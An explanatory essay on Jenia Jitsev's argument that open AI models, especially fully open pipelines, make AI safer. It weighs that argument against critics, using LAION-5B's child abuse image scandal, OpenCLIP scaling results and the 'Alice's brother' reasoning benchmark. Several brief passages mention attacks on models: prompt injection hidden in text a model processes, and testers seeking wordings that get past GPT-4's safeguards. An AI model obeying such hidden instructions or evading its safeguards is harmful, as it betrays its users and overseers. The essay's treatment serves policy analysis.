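# Jenia Jitsev on Open Models and AI Safety, and the Case for Restricting Them

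## Jenia Jitsev, LAION and what an open model is

Jenia Jitsev is a machine learning researcher at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany and a co-founder of LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network), a non-profit association that releases datasets and AI models for free. He studies foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and people then use or adapt for many tasks. GPT-4, which powered ChatGPT in 2023, and the image generator Stable Diffusion are both foundation models. Jitsev believes society can understand and reduce the risks of such models only if independent researchers can inspect how developers build them. Others who take these risks seriously want developers not to release the most capable current models, known as frontier models. They argue that once anyone can download a model, anyone can retrain it for harmful purposes, and nobody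 can undo the release.

Part of the dispute is about what "open" means. Some developers publish only the finished model, while a few also publish the data and code that produced it. Jitsev's argument depends on this difference, which LAION's own work illustrates.

### From neuroscience to supercomputers

*Jenia Jitsev*, a profile by Helmholtz, the association of German research centres that includes Jülich, outlines his career. Jitsev studied computer science and psychology at the University of Bonn, specialising in neuroscience and machine learning, and took a doctorate at Goethe University Frankfurt. He came to Jülich in 2013 to work in neuroscience and medicine, moved to the supercomputing centre in 2017, and now heads its Scalable Learning & Multi-Purpose AI Lab. The lab studies scaling laws, the regular ways a model's performance changes as developers increase its size, data and computing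 power.

That interest leads to the problem of access. In Helmholtz's *Artificial Intelligence for All!*, a 2023 interview with Jitsev and the Jülich researcher Mehdi Cherti, Jitsev said that some abilities improve steadily as models grow, while others are absent from small models and appear suddenly in large ones. If so, a university group that can train only small models will never see some of the behaviour it wants to study. Cherti said that even a comparatively small training run of this kind takes 300,000 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time, or 34 years on a single GPU. Jülich's JUWELS machine has about 4,000 GPUs and could in principle finish the run in a little over three days.

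Few academics have ready access to such a machine. In April 2023, the heise journalist Silke Hahn reported in *Open-source AI* that Jitsev and several colleagues had applied for time on JUWELS and on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge in the United States. Jitsev told her that even these were too small compared with the industrial labs' machines.

### What LAION publishes

In January 2021 OpenAI announced DALL-E, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions, without releasing its code, weights or training data. LAION's founders trace their project to that announcement in an account on the website of Falling Walls, a science foundation that gave them an award in 2023. They wanted to build an open copy of DALL-E and found that they first needed a dataset. The group formed online. Christoph Schuhmann, a Hamburg school teacher, became organisational lead, and LAION's *Team* page still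 lists Jitsev as scientific lead.

Their best-known dataset is LAION-5B, a collection of 5.8 billion images with matching texts. The group gathered the pairs automatically from the public web, using data from Common Crawl, an organisation that archives web pages. It then used CLIP, an OpenAI model that estimates whether an image and a caption belong together, to remove pairs that did not match. Jitsev said in the Helmholtz interview that any research group could repeat the procedure, and that nobody had known beforehand how models trained on such a large, uncurated collection would turn out. The models did about as well as OpenAI's on tasks for which they had seen no worked examples.

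LAION-5B mattered because people used it to train AI models. Stability AI's Stable Diffusion was one of them, and Hahn names Google's Imagen as another image generator that relied on LAION data. Outsiders could now inspect the training data of a widely used image generator, and some later found images of child sexual abuse in it.

The OpenCLIP models came out of the same effort. CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers. Training makes the two lists more similar when an image and caption match and less similar when they don't. OpenAI let anyone download CLIP but kept its training images private. LAION and its partners trained models of the same design at Jülich on open data and published them, and a later study used these models to measure scaling laws. The dataset and the models together won an Outstanding Paper Award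 in 2022 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Helmholtz reports more than 100 million downloads of open models by Jitsev and his LAION team, though this figure doesn't show how many people examined the models for faults.

LAION used OpenAI's CLIP to select the pairs in LAION-5B, so the contents of an open dataset depended in part on a model with secret training data. The first version of Stable Diffusion also used OpenAI's CLIP. Anyone tracing a bias in its pictures could search the LAION images but not CLIP's training data. Jitsev reported that later tests had worked without the CLIP filter, with some loss of performance that more data might make up.

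LAION has since moved into video and audio. LAION's *Blog* lists a video dataset of 13 million hours, an audio-text collection called LAION-Audio-XL, and CLAP2, a family of five audio models. Jitsev co-authored all three.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open

A model's weights are the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. The training pipeline is the process of collecting and filtering the data, training the model and testing it. Developers can publish the weights, the pipeline, both or neither.

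With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through an app or a programming interface. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* puts Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT at this end of the range. GPT-4 was the most prominent example in 2023. Outside researchers could question it, count its errors and look for wordings that got past its safeguards, but OpenAI's technical report left out the model's size, architecture and training data, as Hahn noted. Researchers also couldn't be sure that a repeated experiment tested the same model, since a provider can change a closed model without telling its users.

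An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and retrain, though its developer may keep the data and training method secret. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an example. In August, Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) counted it among the two most powerful open-weight models so far. A researcher can keep a fixed copy, repeat a test exactly, watch the model's internal activity while it answers, and retrain it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. But nobody outside Moonshot can check whether Kimi K3's solution to a hard problem was in its training data, trace a political slant to its source, or train the model again from scratch with one part of the data or method changed. James Landay, who directs the Stanford institute, calls such releases "open distribution" and says they are not open models.

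A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and training records, so that others can reproduce it. The usual example is the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo language models. A researcher can search Olmo's training data for a test question, or remove a class of documents, retrain the model and see whether a behaviour disappears. Retraining tests whether those documents caused the behaviour, which is impossible with the weights alone. Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* names mechanistic interpretability researchers, who try to work out what computations a model performs, as some of the heaviest users of Olmo.

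| Degree | Example | What an outsider can check | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | GPT-4 | Answers to chosen questions | Weights, data, training method; whether the model has changed |
| Open-weight | Kimi K3 | Behaviour of a fixed copy, internal activity, effects of retraining | What the model learned from, and which data caused a behaviour |
| Fully open | Olmo | All of the above, plus the data and each step of training | Whatever the outsider lacks the computing power to rerun |

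The last cell of the table shows a serious limit. Publishing a pipeline allows anyone to repeat the training, but only people with a machine like JUWELS are able to, which is why LAION nearly always demands public supercomputers along with openness. A second limit is that none of today's leading models is fully open, so anyone who studies Olmo has to argue that the findings also apply to more capable systems.

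What counts as "fully open" is slightly unclear. Stanford HAI endorses the top tier of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which it says requires the code, the tooling and either the training data or a thoroughly documented, auditable account of the data. An account may be enough for an auditor, but a researcher who wants to search the documents or train on them again needs the data itself.

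"Open source" is an even looser term, and the one LAION mostly uses. In LAION's *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*, it covers data, training code, the code for running the model and the trained model, which amounts to full openness. Elsewhere, people apply it to any model they can download. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* avoids the phrase for that reason. It argues that openness usually makes ordinary software more secure because many people review the code, whereas users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards with minimal effort.

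### Four terms from the safety debate

Misuse risk is the risk that people will use a model to do harm, for example in cyberattacks or weapons work. It is a particular concern for open weights because a developer who discovers a danger after release cannot recall the copies.

Loss of control is the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and that nobody can correct it. The philosopher Armin Grunwald, whom Hahn quotes, used the phrase differently in 2023. He said the real loss of control was the concentration of power in a few companies, and called the fear of losing control to algorithms pointless. His concern is who owns the technology, and a model could pose either risk without the other.

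Marginal risk is the harm an open model adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already make possible. If a downloadable model explains something library books already explain, its marginal risk is small, even if the subject is alarming. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Sayash Kapoor of Princeton and others, sets out a framework for assessing this risk. Kapoor discusses the paper in TWIML AI's *Assessing the Risks of Open AI Models with Sayash Kapoor* (2024), with biological weapons and fake intimate images as test cases.

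Structured access means letting chosen outsiders examine a model under conditions, without releasing its weights to everyone. It is one way to seek the benefits of openness by other means. Hear This Idea's *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI* discusses a 2023 paper on such alternatives with its author. A developer could in principle show an auditor the whole training pipeline of a closed model. How deeply someone can inspect a model is therefore separate from how many people can download it, though a public release determines both.

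### The documents

Jitsev's statements on safety are few, and some are more his own than others. In order of date they are:

- 27 March 2023, own words: the Jülich interview that Helmholtz reposted. Jitsev answers four of the seven questions and Cherti the other three. Jitsev calls closed development a safety problem because nobody can check independently how a model came about.
- 29 March 2023, co-written: Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research*, ask for a public research facility on the model of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Jitsev is one of four named authors. Open Future's *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023) presented it as an alternative to the moratorium on AI research that another open letter had just demanded. openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023) counts 3,627 signatures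 and marks the petition as failed.
- April 2023, reported remarks: Hahn's article on the petition, in which Jitsev calls publicly funded supercomputers the only way to secure independent research.
- 28 April 2023, signed: LAION's open letter on the draft AI Act, the European Union's law on AI. LAION's *A Call to Protect Open-Source AI in Europe* (2023) gives the date and lists Jitsev among the supporters.
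- After 28 April 2023, reported remarks: Hahn, in *Top researchers on the AI Act*, relays Jitsev's idea that open foundation models could serve as tools for checking other models. She glosses AI safety as protection against negative use, hate speech and unwanted output.
- 21 September 2023, signed: LAION's *Recommendations to the EU Parliament regarding the EU AI Act*, which LAION's *Towards a Transparent AI Future* (2023) introduces. The letter asks legislators to favour open-source models and to regulate uses of AI more than the models themselves.
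- Late 2023, signed: Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, with Jitsev as signatory 47.
- November 2025, signed by LAION but not by Jitsev personally: Mozilla's *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty* (2025).
- 2026, co-written: Cyron and Jitsev, in *Why we in Germany and Europe need to build our own open frontier models*, argue that weights alone reveal too little about how a model will behave. Christian Cyron directs an institute for materials modelling at the Helmholtz centre Hereon.

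The signed letters are the weakest evidence of what Jitsev thinks. LAION issued the two letters to the European Parliament, and Jitsev, as its scientific lead, presumably agrees with their main points, but neither letter names its drafters. The Joint Statement is even weaker evidence, because it has 1,821 signatures and, by its own account, the signatories disagree about how developers should manage and release open source AI.

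## Why Jitsev holds that openness makes AI safer

Jitsev's case is spread over an interview, a petition and a letter from 2023 and a viewpoint from 2026, which together yield five premises. In these texts he and his co-authors answer only the objection that Europe can make do with specialised models or other countries' open-weight ones. The record contains no reply from him to the other objections below.

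### 1. Closed development is itself a safety problem

When the interviewer in Jülich asked what motivated LAION, Jitsev said that companies did not publish their results in a form other scientists could reproduce. Helmholtz quotes him as saying that this made it hard to confirm that a model could do what its developer reported, and that it also "creates various safety issues" because nobody could independently check how the developer had made the model or which data it had used. He did not say what the issues were, but this is the plainest claim about safety that Jitsev has made alone.

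Outsiders could check little about GPT-4, which OpenAI released that same month. OpenAI said it had spent six months making the model safer, but Hahn noted that nobody outside the company knew what that work involved. A researcher could count how often GPT-4 refused dangerous requests, but it was much harder to establish whether OpenAI had removed the underlying ability or only taught the model to refuse certain wordings. Outsiders also had to guess at the model's design. Schuhmann told Hahn that enough was known to build an open equivalent, and sketched how OpenAI might have built GPT-4. Jitsev objected that Schuhmann was mixing up two techniques. He thought it quite certain that GPT-4 was a "mixture of experts", a network in which only some parts work on any given input, and called everything else speculation.

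Secrecy leaves a model's faults undiscovered rather than creating them, so the premise matters to the extent that outsiders would catch faults the developer misses or does not disclose.

The main objection is that outsiders can check a model without everyone getting a copy. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) proposes that developers give vetted auditors privileged access, through either a restricted download or a research interface that lets them retrain the model. An early auditor of this kind was the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that tested GPT-4 for dangerous capabilities before its release. OpenAI also offered prizes to members of the public who reported safety failures in ChatGPT, but few of the more than 1,500 submissions described anything its own testers had not already noticed.

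So some outsiders can check a closed model. But the Alignment Research Center mostly tried to provoke GPT-4 into dangerous behaviour, which a tester can do without learning anything about the training data. Seger and colleagues concede that developers choose their own auditors and may pick friendly ones, so they want governments to consider compulsory audits. An auditor with a legal right to see the data, code and training records would largely resolve Jitsev's safety complaint, even if the developer didn't release the weights. His scientific complaint would remain, because other research groups still couldn't reproduce the results.

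### 2. Weights alone do not explain behaviour

The second premise comes from the undated viewpoint that Jitsev wrote with Christian Cyron, which was online by 3 September 2026. They argue that a frontier model's behaviour depends largely on its training data and methods, and that deducing this behaviour from the weights is "extremely difficult, if possible at all".

Someone who has only a model's weights can run the model and measure what happens inside it, but has no reliable way to work out what it was trained on. For example, an EU-funded consortium released Prelude 9B, a language model with nine billion weights, on 3 December 2026. According to OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, the consortium trained it on about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or more than 1,000 for every weight. The weights cannot hold a full record of so much text, and nothing in them shows which documents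 raised or lowered a given weight.

Knowing the training data also helps testers decide where to look. If a model has learned from thousands of virology papers, a tester who knows this will ask it about virology, while a tester with only the weights has to think of the subject on their own. Seger and colleagues note that people sometimes draw new capabilities out of a model many months after its release.

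All of this counts against calling open-weight models transparent. Published source code shows readers the instructions that programmers wrote. Training, rather than a programmer, produces a model's weights, and they resemble a compiled program, which a computer can run but a person can hardly read. A company that publishes only the weights lets people use and alter the model without showing them why it behaves as it does.

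Jitsev's target has changed since the 2023 petition, in which Schuhmann and colleagues contrasted access to training data with access through a programming interface. The 2026 viewpoint is aimed at people who think open weights are enough. By then, as the Centre for Future Generations observes, Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen dominated the open-weight field.

The consortium released Prelude more fully, publishing the training code, the logs and copies of the model saved during training, so a researcher can find roughly when a behaviour first appeared. It also published training data, although KIberblick's *Prelude 9B* (2026) reports that data from the last training phase is still being prepared.

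Still, people find serious faults without any of this. cep's *European AI Sovereignty Instead of Chinese Models* reports an analysis in which DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, systematically included more Chinese propaganda than ChatGPT, even on lifestyle and cultural topics. Such a comparison needs only the two models' answers. It cannot show whether the slant came from the original text or from deliberate adjustment later, and it would miss any slant that both models share. But a company deciding whether to use DeepSeek-R1 may not need to know the cause.

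The pipeline may not provide enough understanding either, which is a harder problem for Cyron and Jitsev. They hold that assessing a model's risks takes a "complete understanding" of how its developers made it. Developers have the whole pipeline, yet Seger and colleagues write that new behaviours arise unpredictably and that developers do not understand them well. Jitsev's group likewise assembled LAION-5B without knowing how models trained on it would turn out. The pipeline helps most in tracing the cause of a known fault and less in anticipating new ones, so the premise holds better for explaining behaviour than for assessing every risk.

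### 3. Understanding frontier models requires building them

Cyron and Jitsev expect frontier models to be deeply embedded in the economy and public administration by the 2030s. They call thorough assessment of these models a duty of care, and claim that only people who have built some frontier models can understand them in enough detail to do it. The viewpoint gives no evidence that this experience is necessary, but the idea is plausible because outsiders cannot tell from a finished model which data its developers discarded or how they rescued a failing training run. In the 2023 interview, Jitsev had already said such work needs specialists in large-scale training, as well as data and computing power.

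The petition contains the most concrete plan for getting that experience outside companies. Schuhmann and colleagues called on the EU, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and other willing countries to fund an international facility with at least 100,000 accelerators, the chips that train AI models. Researchers in machine learning and supercomputing would run it under the oversight of democratically elected institutions, and it would have secured laboratories for high-risk work. The training run that Cherti said would need 300,000 GPU hours would occupy all of JUWELS for days, but a facility of that size could finish it in about three hours.

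None of this shows that anyone should publish weights. If people learn by building, a public laboratory could train a frontier model, keep the weights private and still gain the same experience. The viewpoint's title refers to "open frontier models", but its conclusion is only that Germany and Europe must be able to build their own. One of its arguments is that those who build a model can use it early and withhold it from others for as long as they like, an advantage that depends on control of the model.

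Cyron and Jitsev also argue for openness on the grounds that how a foundation model comes about is itself a subject for basic research, and that such research requires an open pipeline giving "a broad community" all the relevant information. This supports publishing data, code and training records. It supports publishing weights less directly, since a group with enough computing power could use the published pipeline to train a comparable model. Most groups lack that power, so they would depend on someone releasing the weights or granting access to them. The petition is clearer and asks for the models themselves to be open source.

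European projects already differ on openness. OpenEuroLLM trained Prelude on Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy, and published the model and most of what went into it. *LEAPFROGGING OUR WAY TO EUROPEAN SOVEREIGNTY IN AI* (2025) announced an initiative by SPRIND, Germany's public innovation agency, to bring frontier AI to Europe. SPRIND defines frontier labs as commercial companies with a "clear go-to-market focus", so a government could pay for such a lab and get another closed model.

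Prelude also falls short of a frontier model. It is small, and its design closely follows that of Qwen 3, a Chinese model. Jitsev claims that some abilities appear suddenly at larger scales, which suggests that Prelude's builders have not encountered everything a frontier lab does.

Many people doubt that Europe should attempt more. KIberblick's *Mistral-Chef* (2026) describes an open dispute in the European technology industry. Max Junestrand, head of the Swedish legal software company Legora, considers a competitive European frontier lab unrealistic and would build applications on models bought from others. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, also leans towards using AI rather than building frontier models. Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, calls giving up on frontier models a fundamental mistake. *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und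 europäische KI-Souveränität* (2026), the Science Media Center's summary of statements by Glauner, Ommer and colleagues, states that Europe's best chance of catching up is in specific applications. cep adds that small, well-tuned models often beat general frontier models at specialised industrial tasks.

Much of the doubt is about cost. In 2023 Seger and colleagues estimated that the computing for one frontier model cost $10–100 million, and they expected this to reach $1–10 billion in the coming years. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that Europe hosts 5–6% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States roughly 75%.

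Cyron and Jitsev reply that developing specialised models is not enough for technological sovereignty. They could add that a model that inspects welds well doesn't help a government assess the frontier model in its tax office, but that only shows a need for people who can assess frontier models. Seger and colleagues point out that much evaluation research requires only the ability to query a model, while other safety research requires retraining it or changing its internals. Researchers can do all of this with a model somebody else built.

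### 4. Many examiners find and fix faults sooner

LAION argued that openness makes AI safer when it presented its September 2023 letter to the European Parliament. It wrote that scrutiny by a global community lets people find and fix vulnerabilities promptly, which gives open-source AI a security "unmatched by closed systems". Its example was Linux, an operating system whose code anyone can read and change. Jitsev only signed the letter, but six months earlier he had co-written a petition containing a milder version of the argument, that open models allow academics and enthusiasts to identify and address risks faster.

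A programmer who finds a faulty line in Linux can propose a correction, which the maintainers review and release in the next version. Seger and colleagues agree that openness usually favours defenders in ordinary software, because flaws are easy to find, patches usually remove them completely and automatic updates distribute the patches. They doubt that the same holds for highly capable models.

Developers cannot fix a model by correcting a faulty line of code. Researchers understand its inner workings too poorly to be sure where a failure comes from, and a bias learned from the data may be impossible to remove entirely. Developers also struggle to rule out every bad answer from a language model because its answers are partly random. In addition, a model cannot reliably distinguish ordinary text from a "prompt injection", an instruction that an attacker has hidden in the text the model is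 processing.

Even a good fix may not reach the copies people have already downloaded, because users may not know it exists or it may not work with their other software. Seger and colleagues note that ordinary open-source programs have this problem too, but they see a further difficulty with AI. A software patch normally protects the person who installs it, whereas a safety update to a model often removes one of the model's abilities. Someone who makes nude art with an image generator has a reason to keep the old version, and so does someone who wants to misuse a model.

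This objection is mostly about fixing faults, where closed models have the advantage because a provider can correct the model for all its users at once. On finding faults, Seger and colleagues come close to LAION's position. They write that a large pool of contributors will be instrumental in exploring problems nobody has thought of, and that some behaviours appear only after someone modifies the weights. What outsiders find in an old model can also help developers make the next one safer.

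The comparison with Linux also conflicts with Jitsev's argument about weights. Linux works as an example because programmers can read its source code, but nobody can read a model's weights in that way. The comparison suits a fully open model better, though repairing one still takes a lot of computing power. A researcher who discovers harmful documents in Prelude's data cannot simply delete them from the finished model. Removing their influence with confidence means training the model again without them, and OpenEuroLLM used 1,024 GPUs for the original run, while a Linux contributor can often work on a laptop. Seger and colleagues add that some outside safety researchers cannot run the most capable models, so many people who are free to examine an open model will never be able to.

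### 5. Dependence on a few developers is a risk in its own right

The last premise is political. Schuhmann and colleagues warned in the petition that schools, government agencies and countries were coming to depend on a few large corporations with little transparency or public accountability. They wrote that technologies like GPT-4 were too powerful to be controlled by a select few, and that these companies often pursued short-term profit. Schuhmann told Hahn that it would be risky for humanity if the world's population relied on opaque commercial products through a single programming interface. He said academic research was already in that position, because even NASA's biggest computer was only half as fast as the one at Stability AI, then a young start-up.

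By 2026 the worry was about countries as well as companies. Cyron and Jitsev point out that developers can withhold the weights of any new release, and that politicians can stop them from publishing. They write that both had happened recently, though only temporarily, but they don't name the cases. They also see no evidence that anyone can adapt an older open model to match the next generation. They argue that if Europe lost access to new models, it would fall behind in research, industry and society, which they call an "existential risk". They use the phrase to refer to Europe's future, though in the debate about AI safety it usually refers to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

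Access to a closed model can also disappear quickly. In June 2026 the US government placed Anthropic's closed model Fable 5 under export control. Ross writes in *Europe can and must break free from AI dependencies* that people, companies and research institutions outside the United States were shut out. Anthropic's models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis of US model licensing.

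The political premise does not depend on the technical ones. Even if independent auditors had found every closed model safe, a hospital that relied on one would still be in trouble if its provider raised the price or a foreign government blocked access. Conversely, a European company with a closed frontier model would make Europe less dependent on the United States and China, but outsiders would know no more about that model than they do about GPT-4. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI as a Democratic Countermodel to Private Dominance* treats concentration as a political challenge about who gets to shape systems that influence society.

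Publishing weights is at best a partial remedy for concentrated power. Bertelsmann Stiftung's list of dominant companies includes DeepSeek, which releases its weights. These companies also control computing capacity, training data and cloud services, which releasing weights does not redistribute. The Centre for Future Generations warns that if Europe adopted Chinese open-weight models uncritically, it would merely exchange one dependency for another. Seger and colleagues would rather address concentrated power through democratic oversight of how companies develop AI, which does not require releasing weights.

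A downloaded model gives its user some independence, because neither the developer nor a government can switch it off remotely. This benefit is limited because the copy soon falls behind newer models, as Cyron and Jitsev's point about older generations implies. This independence exists because nobody can recall a released model, which also worries Seger and colleagues.

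## What outsiders have found with and without open access

LAION's own dataset is the clearest case of an outsider finding a serious fault because the developer had published the data. But by then, many people had copied the dataset and companies had trained popular image generators on it.

### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

Each entry in LAION-5B gives a picture's web address, its caption and some automatically generated information, including a score for how likely the picture is to be "unsafe", which mostly means pornographic. The dataset doesn't include the pictures themselves, so people who train a model on it have to download them. LAION tried to filter out illegal material before release, but its engineers knew they might miss some. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) quotes the lead engineer, Richard Vencu, who wrote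 in a public chat in 2021 that there was "no guarantee all of them are out".

David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, began investigating in September 2023 after a tip from the AI researcher Alex Champandard. American law doesn't allow Thiel's team to view child abuse images, so he had to search without looking. He started with the entries that LAION's software had scored as most unsafe and sent their addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares a picture's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may view such material, checked the matches. Thiel then searched the dataset for entries resembling the confirmed ones and put those through PhotoDNA too. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, also used software that can flag abuse images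 missing from the databases. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

According to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), a search of more than 32 million entries found 3,226 suspected abuse images. Outside bodies confirmed 1,008 of them.

Thiel relied on LAION's openness, using its "unsafe" scores to decide where to begin and its numerical descriptions of the pictures to search for similar ones. He told Justin Hendrix in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023) that he could do the analysis only because the developers had been transparent about their training material. He suspected that other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees, and wanted closed developers to open their training data to public audit.

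LAION-5B had been public for more than a year before anyone confirmed that it contained child abuse images. In August 2022 someone reported a suspicious entry to Hugging Face, a website that hosted the dataset, and waited seven months for an answer. When Champandard raised the problem publicly, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, Margaret Mitchell, replied that people had spent a lot of time looking for abuse images and had found none. Most people who could download LAION-5B had neither the legal right nor the tools to search it properly. Thiel needed both open data and databases that child protection groups share with very few people.

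LAION could have asked those groups for help before publishing anything. Thiel said their help would have removed every abuse image they already knew of. A developer that keeps its data secret could run the same check, so the case supports openness mainly as protection against developers who don't check well enough.

### The repair, and the models it did not reach

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, a day before Thiel's report appeared. On 30 August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion entries. LAION (2024) had compared the old dataset with 16.2 million fingerprints from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and with a list from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had reported. Human Rights Watch (2024) had also found personal photos of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in the old dataset,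 and LAION removed some children's photos too.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and estimates that about 1,228 of these links were already dead. Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what he had found. LAION's figure is an upper bound only for images that the child protection groups already knew about, because unreported images aren't on any list. A link that was dead by the end of 2023 may well have worked when somebody trained a model in 2022.

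Thiel had worried that a corrected dataset would serve as a guide to the illegal images, because anyone could compare the two versions and see which addresses had been removed. LAION therefore also removed tens of millions of other entries, so the comparison reveals very little. Anyone with an old copy can clean it by deleting every entry that is missing from the new one. Thiel had earlier told 404 Media that the LAION datasets should probably be scrapped, but when the new version came out he commended LAION for significant improvements.

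However, LAION could only urge people to clean their copies. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* points out that it is hard to clean an open dataset or stop its distribution when no central authority hosts the data.

Cleaning the dataset also did not change the models people had already trained on it, which Thiel considered the source of most of the harm. The worst was Stable Diffusion 1.5, released by the company Runway. Thiel estimated that people had built thousands of other models from it, and he knew of at least five recent cases in which someone appeared to have used such models to make sexual images of schoolchildren. Stability AI, which funded Stable Diffusion, said it had disagreed with Runway's decision to release version 1.5. Its own version 2.0 was trained on better-filtered data, but many users disliked the result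 and stayed with 1.5, as Seger and colleagues predict will happen when a safety update removes something users want. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that Runway removed 1.5 from Hugging Face only in the week LAION re-released the dataset.

The abuse images in the training data may not have been the main reason these models could produce such pictures. Thiel's report says the images probably had some influence, but that a model can also produce such pictures by combining what it has learned about children with what it has learned about sex. Removing 2,236 links would not prevent that. Thiel therefore wanted developers to consider leaving out all explicit material, or all pictures of children.

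Google's experience with an earlier dataset, LAION-400M, makes a better case for keeping models closed. Google trained its first Imagen model on LAION-400M and internal data. Imagen's own developers audited LAION-400M and found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, and Google never released that model. But outsiders could check only the LAION part of the training data and had to take Google's word for the rest.

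LAION drew the opposite lesson from its own case. In its announcement of Re-LAION-5B, which names no individual authors, it called an open approach to datasets "the most effective and safe one" because anyone can inspect and help improve them. Jitsev's own recorded comment, an X post quoted by 404 Media, is narrower. In it, he called Re-LAION-5B the first dataset of its kind and size "to be thoroughly cleaned" of suspected links known to LAION's partners. The record contains no comment from him on the models trained with the old version.

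### Same design, different data

Finding a bad picture in a dataset is much easier than showing how it affected a model. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), which Jitsev co-wrote, compared OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP, LAION's copy trained on public data. The study ran into the same difficulty with ordinary training data.

They trained OpenCLIP models of several sizes on 80 million, 400 million and about 2 billion image-text pairs, using up to 1,520 GPUs at once, and measured how quickly errors fell as the computing used for training increased. The error rate E followed a power law, E = βC^α, where C is the amount of computing and β is a constant. The exponent α is negative, and the further it is below zero, the more a model gains from extra computing. The table gives the exponents and the fall in errors each implies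 for ten times as much computing.

| Task | OpenCLIP, LAION data | CLIP, OpenAI's private data |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying photos (ImageNet) | −0.11 (22% fewer errors) | −0.16 (31%) |
| Classifying altered or unusual photos | −0.13 (26%) | −0.24 (42%) |
| Matching pictures and captions (MS-COCO) | −0.08 (17%) | −0.05 (11%) |
| Matching pictures and captions (Flickr30K) | −0.19 (35%) | −0.10 (21%) |

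OpenAI's models gained more from scale at classifying pictures, and LAION's at matching pictures with captions. Two models of the same size, OpenAI's CLIP and LAION's OpenCLIP, were almost equal at classification on ImageNet, with 75.5% for CLIP and 75.2% for OpenCLIP, but at caption matching on MS-COCO, OpenCLIP scored 71.1% and CLIP 61.1%.

Cherti and colleagues attribute this to the training data. They had largely copied OpenAI's training method, and the main remaining difference was the batch size, the number of examples a model processes before each update to its weights. Changing the batch size in control experiments moved the results by only 0.2–0.5%. The data is therefore the most likely explanation, though the comparison includes only three OpenAI models. Training OpenCLIP on OpenAI's pictures would settle the question, but OpenAI has never released them.

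This study is good evidence for Jitsev's premise that weights alone don't explain behaviour. OpenAI had published CLIP's weights, which let outsiders measure the difference but not establish its cause. The study is about performance, though, and doesn't show that anyone needs the training data to recognise a dangerous model.

### A puzzle about Alice's brother

Jitsev's other main piece of evidence comes from testing finished models, many of them closed, on problems like this one: Alice has three brothers and two sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is three, because Alice is his sister too. In general, if Alice has M sisters, her brother has M + 1.

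In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (2026), Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, including Jitsev, gave this puzzle to dozens of language models. The versions differed only in the numbers of brothers and sisters, which never went above seven, so all were equally hard. A model that understood the puzzle should have done about equally well on every version. They tested each combination of model, version and instruction style at least 30 times, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

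GPT-4 answered correctly almost every time with one set of numbers and almost never with another. Its average rate of correct answers was 0.48, compared with 0.59 for GPT-4o and 0.51 for Claude 3 Opus. Most other models of that generation stayed below 0.4, and several never answered correctly.

To check whether something simpler was causing the failures, Nezhurina and colleagues asked different questions about the same family: how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are altogether. The last question has the same answer as the original puzzle, M + 1. Models that had failed the puzzle did well on these questions, so they could handle the arithmetic and the family relations, but they couldn't reliably work out that Alice is one of her brother's sisters.

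Newer "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did better but still had trouble. Nezhurina and colleagues tested them on AIW (Alice in Wonderland) Friends, a variant that replaces brothers and sisters with male and female friends. The table compares the results with scores on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition for school pupils.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIW Friends |
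|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.798 | 0.588 |
| R1-distilled Qwen-32B | 0.726 | 0.003 |
| R1-distilled Llama-70B | 0.700 | 0.537 |
| s1.1-32B | 0.647 | 0.698 |
| R1-distilled Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.107 |

The "distilled" models are smaller ones trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. The Qwen-32B result is the most striking, and a little odd, since a much smaller Qwen model did better. Still, someone choosing a model by its competition score would have had no warning of this failure.

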